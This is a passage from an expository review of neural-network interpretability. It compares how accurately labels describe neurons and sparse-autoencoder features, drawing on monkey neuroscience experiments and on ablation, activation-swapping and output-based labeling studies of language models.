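*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures both for the same units. Suppose that every text belongs to one of two categories, Y. To measure what a unit encodes, the study sorts its activations into eight ranges and calculates how much knowing the range, b, reduces the uncertainty about the category:

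information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y | b)

Here H is entropy and P(b) is the share of texts whose activation falls in range b. To measure use, the study sets the unit's output to zero and records how much less probable the correct answer becomes:

effect of removal = average of [log p(answer) − log p(answer with the unit at zero)]

If the two categories are equally common and a unit is active for only one of them, its information gain is 1 bit, the highest possible. But if every later layer gives that unit a weight of zero, removing it has no effect. Simulation scores have the same limitation, because researchers calculate them from recordings without changing the network.

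### Stimulating cells that prefer one direction

In monkeys, more than 90 percent of the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region, prefer motion in a particular direction. "Upward motion" is a reasonable label for some of them, but this preference doesn't show that a monkey uses the neurons to judge motion. Salzman and colleagues tested whether it does in a 1990 stimulation experiment. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes that experiment and two related ones.

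The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together and the rest appeared at random positions. They then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. Neighbouring MT cells prefer similar directions, so a weak current could excite a cluster of cells with the same preference. The researchers applied the current on a random half of the trials, while the dots were moving.

They tested 62 sites in three monkeys, and the current significantly changed the judgments at 30 of them. At 29 of those, the monkeys chose the cells' preferred direction more often. In one experiment, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7 percent of the dots move in that direction, and in another, an extra 20.1 percent.

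The effect of the current shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells covered. The position of the dots shouldn't have mattered if the current had just pushed the monkeys' eyes towards one of the lights without changing what they saw. In one case, the researchers stimulated two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart that preferred opposite directions, and the judgments shifted in opposite directions.

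Destroying part of MT also impaired the monkeys' judgments of motion. In the affected half of the visual field, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together as it had before to judge their motion. It could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before, so the impairment was specific to motion.

For these cells, then, the label based on recordings also describes what the animal uses them for, although the evidence is for clusters of cells rather than single ones. Newsome and colleagues also point out that they chose the display to suit the cells, so most motion perception could still depend on other areas.

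### Silencing cells that predict a decision

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which many researchers thought accumulated the evidence for a decision. While a monkey watches moving dots, the average firing rate in LIP gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger, so it looks like a running total of the evidence.

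LIP activity also predicts the monkey's choice. To measure this, researchers sort trials with identical stimuli by the monkey's choice. A neuron's choice probability is the chance that it fires more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other, so 0.5 means its activity is unrelated to the choice. Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into each area.

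| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the drug | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

The monkeys decided almost as well with the LIP cells silenced, even though anyone labeling neurons from these recordings would have labeled LIP "decision". The drug did work, because in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

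One explanation is that another area makes the decision and sends LIP a copy. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* warns that choice probabilities, which researchers often interpret as evidence that a neuron contributes to the choice, can come from such top-down signals. Conversely, an MT neuron can contribute to the choice and still have a choice probability near 0.5 if it is one of many that do.

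### Did other areas take over?

Perhaps LIP normally matters for decisions, but other areas take over when it is silenced. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, tested this in four monkeys. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the monkeys' choices throughout each session.

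In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias faded almost completely by trial 500, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next. An experiment that averaged over long sessions with experienced animals could therefore have missed the bias.

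The brain may compensate even faster than this. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used light to suppress MT neurons and found that this affected decisions only briefly (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, 2018). Jeurissen and colleagues interpret that result as compensation within a single trial.

Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and between sessions and found no sign of it. Silencing LIP also made no clear difference when they placed both targets on the same side to limit help from the other half of the brain. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment silenced only some of the relevant neurons. They add that its moving pattern may have been so conspicuous that the monkeys did not need to accumulate evidence.

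The newer results show that LIP influences choices, but they don't clearly show that it accumulates evidence about motion. Silencing it mainly biased the monkeys toward one side and had no consistent effect on their sensitivity to the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that they would expect a bias, because the LIP in the other half of the brain also represents the evidence for both choices. Either way, finding that silencing an area changes nothing is weaker evidence against a function than it seems.

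A trained network with fixed weights can't relearn a task during an experiment, so slow compensation of this kind doesn't arise. But it may already contain a backup. Suppose an output equals the larger of two units' activations, and both are 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

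*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that, for this reason, a complete account would require testing every combination of components. With n components, that takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, or about a million for 20 components. Researchers therefore can't rule out every backup in a large network.

### Deleting units from image networks

Researchers often treated a unit's selectivity for one class of image, such as dogs, as a sign of its importance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues deleted units from trained networks and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much a network's accuracy depended on a unit.

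Bolei Zhou and colleagues looked at accuracy on each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that deleting one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. Both can be true because, in a network that recognises 1,000 classes, losing 40 percentage points on five of them lowers the average by only 0.2 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found some units that mattered for most classes, some that mattered for only a few and some that didn't matter at all.

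To test the label "dogs" by deletion, researchers should therefore check whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs in particular. *CRANE* (2026) takes this approach with language-model neurons that seem specific to one language. It switches off a set of these neurons and checks whether performance drops more in that language than in others. The comparison helps distinguish a specific function from general damage, as the striped patterns did in the MT experiment.

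Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead of deleting units afterwards. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity for classes. In one network, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

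A network can thus learn the task with hardly any selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Leavitt and Morcos's networks learned to do without selective units from the start, much as the monkeys learned to manage without part of LIP.

### Swapping values between two prompts

Deleting a unit can show that it matters, but not that it carries the information its label names. To test that, Huang and colleagues used the swap described earlier, which gives a neuron in GPT-2 XL the value it takes in a different prompt, such as one that names another year. If the answer doesn't change to match the other prompt, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that determines the answer.

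A neuron is rarely the only one with its label, so Huang and colleagues also swapped many neurons at once. They chose six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals) and two tasks for each, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. For each task they made 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often the swap produced the answer that belonged to the other prompt. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons:

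- by the scores of OpenAI's labels for the concept
- at random
- by how closely the neurons' recorded activations followed the concept in the test prompts

On most tasks, using labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Labels about numbers worked better than random choice, but still far worse than choosing by recorded activations.

The method that used recorded activations succeeded, which suggests that much of the problem was with the labels. A neuron's response to a concept, unlike activity in LIP, was a useful guide to whether the neuron mattered. The comparison was a little unfair, though, because the method could use activations from the test prompts.

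Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label implied. Even in the first layer, where the effect was concentrated in relatively few neurons, they had to swap the best 20 percent to get 80 percent of it. Each neuron may still contribute a little. If 500 neurons contributed equally to the signal for the year, swapping one would change that signal by only 0.2 percent, too little to change the answer.

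A finer measurement can detect such small effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses the margin between two possible answers:

margin = score of the correct token − score of the alternative

The answer to one of its questions is "Scar", which the model has to reach by way of "Simba". If an intervention reduces the margin between the two names from 3 to 2.8, the model still answers "Scar", but the neurons have had a measurable effect.

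The study also uses four kinds of intervention, which remove different things. Setting a neuron to zero can produce activity that the network never normally has, for example if the neuron's usual value is around 5. Using the neuron's average value avoids this while still removing the information about the current prompt. The third method uses the neuron's value from some other prompt, and the fourth uses its value from a prompt chosen for the purpose, as Huang and colleagues did.

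Huang and colleagues' negative result comes from 12 tasks, OpenAI's first set of labels and a model from 2019. A neuron could also pass a test they didn't try. They acknowledge this, noting that neurons with the same vague label may do different jobs, such as detecting a number in an early layer and comparing two numbers in a later one.

### "Business competition" and "war"

A label can correctly describe what activates a unit and still give a poor idea of what the unit does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition. Increasing its activation makes the model produce more words about war. "Business competition" is therefore an accurate label for the feature's input, and "war" is an accurate label for its output. Together,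 the labels suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Choosing only one of the labels could lead to mistakes. "Business competition" would do well in a simulation test but would not describe the feature's effect. "War" would do badly because the feature is active on so much text that isn't about war. Someone who switched the feature off to stop a model writing about battles might mostly affect its financial news.

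A model's structure makes it possible to estimate a unit's effect without collecting any texts. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model compares the total with a stored pattern for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest scores. An active unit adds its own pattern to the total, so its direct effect on a token is roughly:

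change in score = activation × (unit's pattern · token's pattern)

The dot means multiply and add, as before. Suppose the pattern for "war" is (1, 0), the pattern for "meeting" is (0, 1) and the unit's pattern is (0.8, −0.2). At an activation of 5, the unit adds 4 to the score for "war" and subtracts 1 from the score for "meeting". Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the unit multiplies the probability of "war" relative to "meeting" by e⁵, or about 148.

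Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version of this calculation VocabProj. It finds the 50 tokens that a unit raises most and the 50 it lowers most, and a language model summarises them as a label. VocabProj ignores what later layers do with the unit's output, and it works less well for early layers. A second method, TokenChange, includes those effects by fixing the unit at a high activation in 32 random passages and measuring which tokens' scores change most. In a model with 2 billion parameters, labeling from activating texts took about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

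### Testing both kinds of label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers had the model containing the unit continue openings such as "I think" while they fixed the unit at various high and low activations. They repeated this with two random units. Another language model then used the label to pick the labeled unit's texts from the three sets, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

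In the main results, labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. This was also true of the neuron labels from Choi and colleagues, who had chosen them for high simulation scores. However, output-based labels didn't always do better on the output test. The table shows the share of labels that passed for one set of features from Llama-3.1-8B.

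| Source of the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One label written from all three kinds of data | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Here the output-based labels had little or no advantage on the output test and did much worse on the input test. Combining the sources helped, but even the best labels failed the output test almost half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy.

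The researchers also compared the input label with the VocabProj label for 100 features of another model, Gemma 2 2B. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different but complementary aspects, such as "business competition" and "war". For another 23 percent, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 percent the two had no clear connection. All the labels had passed both tests, so a disagreement doesn't simply mean that one was wrong.

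Output labels can also help find a unit's inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that were never active in a large sample of text and wrote prompts using the tokens and labels from their two methods. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the running total, but only 9 percent of those from inside the layers. Many of the successful prompts contained just one token after the marker that starts a text, so they don't show when the features would be active in ordinary writing.

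Output labels also miss some of what units do, because they depend on the model's vocabulary. A unit that tracks a token's position in a sentence, for example, may not favour any particular words.

### Scoring an effect

Paulo and colleagues score output labels with a different method, called intervention scoring. They found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. The feature is active when such words are likely to come next, and many different sentences can lead up to them. A unit with a complicated input label might therefore have a simple effect.

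To score a label, they generate text from the same prompt with and without the intervention, and have a language model estimate how probable the label is after reading each version:

score = average of [log p(label after changed text) − log p(label after normal text)]

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 2 percent after the changed text and 0.5 percent after the normal text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how much each one changes the model's next-token probabilities.

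Features of a trained sparse autoencoder had higher intervention scores than those of a random one, and they scored higher with their own labels than with labels from other features. Across the features of one layer, intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to label from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to label from their effects.

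This means that discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose some whose effects are easy to describe. It doesn't show that a good input label makes a bad output label, because Paulo and colleagues wrote separate labels for the two tests.

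## Are learned features easier to label than neurons?

Neuron labels score poorly on average, so many researchers have switched to labeling the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In most published comparisons, features get better labels. But features are active much less often than neurons, and some of the usual tests are easier for rarely active units, whatever those units represent.

### How an autoencoder learns

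An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives a layer's activations as a list of numbers, x, and calculates how strongly each feature is present. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use this formula for feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, b is an offset shared by all the features, and cᵢ sets how close the match has to be before the feature becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their strengths:

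x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

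Take the earlier layer of two neurons that stores years, fruit and courtrooms. Set b to 0 and λ to 0.1, and suppose that a text about years produces the activations (0.87, 0.5). The autoencoder could rebuild them in several ways:

| Active features | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 at 0.87 and neuron 2 at 0.5 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.137 |
| "Years" direction at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
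| "Years" direction at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |

The penalty favours the "years" direction over the two separate neurons, which is how training can find the pattern without anyone naming it. The cheapest option slightly understates the amount of "years", so the penalty causes some error even when the direction is exactly right. (Some SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the k strongest features on each token.)

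Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder this simple partly because they worried that a more powerful method might use the activations to recover features that the network itself can't access.

Sparse coding has roots in neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, who later criticised the standard account of V1, published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They searched for a set of components that could rebuild small pieces of photographs with only a few active at a time. The components they found resembled the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped in V1, with excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side. In that model, each learned component corresponds to a neuron, whereas researchers use SAEs on the assumption that the meaningful components are not the neurons.

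### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. In the run they mainly studied, which had 4,096 features, one feature responds mostly to Arabic script, a pattern that individual neurons don't reveal. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate this feature and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of it.

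The researchers picked that feature because it was easy to check, so they also tested more typical ones. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at text from evenly spaced levels of activation, not just the highest, and gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific description that fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the output. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron.

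Automated tests gave similar results. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a label for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 short excerpts, half of them chosen from across its range of activation. The predictions were better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next, and was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The activation scores are weaker evidence than they look, because features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score, much as in the random networks described earlier.

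Cunningham and colleagues studied the running total that the layers add to in small Pythia language models. They compared SAE features with four alternatives: the total's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). They labeled 150 units of each kind and scored the labels using OpenAI's mixture of top and random excerpts. The features scored far higher in the early layers, but ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the features had almost no advantage in the final layer. The researchers suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output.

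Paulo and colleagues did the most to compare neurons fairly. They made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 or 256 most active ones on each token. They then tested each label on 100 passages that activated the unit, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 that did not. The table gives the median scores.

| Units | Gemma 2 9B: fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B: detection | Llama 3.1 8B: fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B: detection |
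|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (largest SAE) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Top 32 neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Top 256 neurons per token | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Random labels scored 0.51 on both tests, so the Llama neurons did barely better than chance. Llama features from an SAE trained on the layers' own outputs scored 0.79 on both tests. The gap therefore remains even when the features come from the layers, where the neurons are, instead of from the running total.

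Interventions show that the network can also use these directions. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that fitted the feature's label instead of continuing to count. Cunningham and colleagues used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and swapped in feature strengths from a prompt in which Vanessa replaced Bob. They needed to swap fewer features than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the other prompt. They did not test single neurons this way, so the result supports sparse features only over PCA directions.

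### Lists that change with the autoencoder

Neurons are part of the network itself, whereas learned features belong to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train afterwards. If features were the original network's true units, retraining the SAE should find them again. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights shared only about 30 percent of their features.

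A larger dictionary doesn't solve this. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) ran a similar test on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder in the pair had one with closely matching encoder and decoder weights. Increasing the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million raised the number of shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000, or about 2 percent of the larger dictionary.

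Bricken and colleagues had found more agreement, even between two separately trained language models. They matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But two features with a correlation of 0.72 can still differ, and a one-layer model probably has fewer features that could differ between runs. If a feature appears in only one run, its label can be accurate but describes how that run divided up the activity at least as much as it describes the network.

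The number of features in an SAE also affects what each one represents. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. In one larger run, over a hundred features responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Splitting can reveal real distinctions, as it did with base64, but it also means that the researcher's choice of SAE size partly determines how specific the labels will be.

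Splitting can leave a broad feature unexpectedly inactive on some cases it should cover. In a sample of Arabic text, the Arabic feature failed to respond to five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. David Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because a narrower feature takes over cases from the broad one. "Arabic script" is still a sensible label for the broad feature, but someone using it would wrongly predict a response to those five prefixes.

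The sparsity penalty helps explain why this happens. Suppose "Arabic" and "al-" have directions at right angles, and a token contains one unit of each. Activating both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activity with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore incurs a smaller penalty if it learns a combined feature for "al-" in Arabic and leaves the general Arabic feature off for that token, even if the network represents the two separately. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may favor combined features too strongly, but they suspect the network uses some combined features itself. For example, the words likely to follow "the" in a physics text differ from those likely to follow it elsewhere.

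Even a perfect set of labels would leave some of the layer unexplained, because the features reconstruct its activations imperfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's neuron activations with the 4,096-feature reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit that the neurons provide for predicting text. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent. The researchers warn against reading these figures as the share of the layer they understand, since the last few percent may require a great many rare features, and some features have no clear interpretation.

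*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether these methods find a network's true units by training an SAE and a transcoder on a model in which each layer's output is a sum of a few known directions. The transcoder's directions had an average similarity to the known ones that was 53 percent higher than the SAE's. An SAE can therefore miss directions that another method recovers better, perhaps because it is trained only on a layer's output, without information about how the layer produced it.

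Features don't always help with practical tasks either. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 tasks of sorting texts into two classes. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of the network's activations to examples people have already sorted. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found that SAE features were worse for steering a model's output than features built from groups of neurons. These results matter less to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, because logistic regression can't lead them to discover that a model distinguishes two kinds of base64.

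### The busiest features

An average label score counts every feature equally, but a few features do much more than their share. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total strength of all the features:

dominance = |fᵢ| / Σ |fⱼ|

If the features' strengths on a token add up to 10 and one feature supplies 3, its dominance on that token is 0.3. Across the SAEs studied, which each had about 4,000 to 130,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total.

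Zhang and Wang sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 SAEs and tested whether the dominant ones were as easy to label as the rest. They gave a language model a feature's label and three texts, one that activates the feature weakly, one moderately and one strongly, and had it rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the highest average dominance, compared with 64.1 percent for the others. The dominant features scored lower in about 65 percent of the SAEs, and the deficit was statistically significant for five of the seven types of SAE.

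The difference is small, and a wrong order doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic. A feature for Arabic script could have one clear meaning and still fail because its label doesn't explain why some Arabic text activates it more than other Arabic text. Zhang and Wang have better evidence from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the concepts and needed no language model to judge the results. The dominant features in these SAEs were also less likely to respond to only one concept. The deficit in the language models persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active about equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

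The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. In the typical SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Labels based on inputs can suggest two functions where the network may have only one. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active on 316 and 57 tokens, with only seven in common, so separate labels would look right. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activity in places where neither was normally active, both raised the score of the same next word, "aim", in at least 15 of 18 prompts. They call this sharding, because the SAE has divided one effect among features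 that respond in different contexts.

In this study, a simple average across features makes an SAE look slightly better than the features responsible for most of its activity would suggest. The study compares features only with one another, so it doesn't show that neurons are easier to label.

### Neurons without their weak activations

Several recent papers argue that the usual comparisons underestimate neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. In some settings it found circuits of neurons as small and accurate as those built from learned features. It recommends comparing any new method for learning features with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues in which neurons matched learned features on standard benchmarks once weak activations were removed.

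Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's positive and negative ends as separate units, as Choi and colleagues did, and then kept only the strongest few dozen activations on each token. They scored the resulting units with a sorting test, which measures how well a language model can tell one unit's activating texts from another's.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations alone, but clearly worse on texts from the whole range of activation. This helps to explain why earlier studies favoured features so strongly, since both Jermyn's ratings and the tests by Paulo and colleagues included weaker activations. It also means that a label based on a neuron's strongest activations may fit them as well as a feature's label would, but is less likely to fit the weaker ones.

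Many transcoder features are versions of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder weights both closely match those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, these features often supplied around half of all feature activity in late layers. In the later layers of the Gemma models, their share of activity rose from 58 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 83 percent in one with 27 billion. Neuron features are less common in early layers. Even in late layers they are a minority of the features, but they supply a large share of the activity because each is active more often than most. In most pairs of training runs, more than half of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features.

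Neel Nanda's replication of Anthropic's work seems to contradict this. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that only 4 percent of its features were well explained by a single neuron, while 92 percent were spread over many neurons. But Nanda counted features instead of weighting them by activity, and he used an SAE on a tiny model, while Shabalin and Piotrowski used transcoders on much larger ones.

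In at least one case, neuron features are important to a model's performance. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in transcoders, and removing their contribution reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

Learned features still have advantages, especially for narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit that best indicated whether the phrase was present. Neurons scored 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each chosen unit most contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the learned features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons could help to detect the phrases while responding most strongly to other text.

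Learned features can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer became active, none of them specific to red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that were specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that learned features can resolve it, but they are unsure to what extent the network itself represents such features.

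### Better units or just rarer ones?

When a detection test draws its inactive passages at random, a sparse unit can score higher than a frequently active one even if their labels are equally inaccurate. Suppose a label matches all of a unit's active passages and an equal number of inactive ones. If the unit is active in only one passage in 1,000, the label loses almost no balanced accuracy. If the unit is active in one passage in five, the label wrongly accepts a quarter of the inactive passages, and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.875.

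On ordinary text, simulation has the opposite bias. Suppose a simulator finds every token that activates a unit, but also wrongly predicts activity on 0.1 percent of the others. The score is above 0.99 for a unit active on one token in ten, but only about 0.71 for a unit active on one in 1,000. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues reweighted their excerpts to represent ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

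Paulo and colleagues only partly correct for sparsity by using the top 32 neurons. This makes the number of active units per token similar for neurons and features, but there are far more features, so each one is still active less often. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. If 32 count as active on each token, the average neuron is active on about one token in 450. The largest SAE has about 262,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at once, so the average feature is active on less than one token in 4,000.

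But rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Going from 256 active neurons to 32 made each Llama neuron active an eighth as often on average, but raised the median fuzzing score by only 0.01. Making the neurons another ten times rarer seems unlikely to add the remaining 0.26. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

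"Towards Monosemanticity" shows why a model can favor a polysemantic neuron, using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely inputs, each of which should lead to a different next word. If the neuron is active for only one input, the model predicts the next word perfectly for that input and has to guess among three words for the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for two inputs, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so forcing neurons to be sparse doesn't necessarily make them easier to label.

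Neuron features are typically active about a third as often as the neurons they match, mostly on texts where those neurons are strongly active. The transcoder seems mainly to have raised the activation threshold for a direction the network already had. If such a feature gets a better label than its neuron, the higher threshold is probably the main reason.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare units that are active equally often. They could take neurons, learned features and random directions from the same layer, and raise the thresholds until each unit was active on the same share of tokens. The same explainer would label all of them from the full range of their remaining activations. The tests would need passages that almost fit each label, and several samples of text, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of sample can affect scores more than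 the type of SAE does. If the features still had better labels, their directions would be better units for labeling. If the neurons' labels were just as good, the features' advantage would have come from sparsity. If the random directions' labels were just as good too, researchers could learn little about any of the units from a high score.

Raising the threshold discards activity that the network may use, and label scores don't measure that loss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the model's predictions became much worse. After they trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output, the predictions recovered and were closer to the original model's than those of a model using transcoders. The comparison would therefore also need to measure how well the network works at each threshold. Otherwise, the units with the best labels could be the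 ones that leave out the most activity.

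## Can groups of units be described better than single units?

Labelling a neuron or a learned feature assumes that each unit has a meaning of its own. Many neuroscientists no longer assume this about brain cells. *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019) reviews the research that led them to analyse neurons in groups, including studies of how neurons' firing varies together and how well a program can read a variable from many cells at once. It argues that neuroscientists are coming to treat populations, not single neurons, as the essential unit of computation.

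Neuroscientists study groups of neurons partly because single neurons are hard to interpret. Vaccari and colleagues recount that a motor cortex neuron's firing follows both broad features of a movement, such as its speed, and details, such as muscle force, and that its relationship to the movement changes over time. They also describe recordings by Meister and colleagues from LIP, a brain area whose average activity looks like a running total of evidence. Single LIP neurons mixed the evidence with irrelevant information, such as whether a target was visible in the neuron's receptive field, and the running total appeared only in the activity of the population.

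Two views of what an explanation should contain underlie this shift. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, researchers explain thinking by finding what each neuron computes and where it sends the result. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, they explain it through patterns of activity across a population, and a single neuron matters only for what it adds to those patterns. Both views have followers among researchers who study artificial networks. Representation engineering, for example, locates and edits a model's representation of a concept, and He et al. trace it to the Hopfieldian view.

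### Reading a shape from three neurons

The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for three neurons and four pictures.

| Neuron | Red circle | Red triangle | Blue circle | Blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
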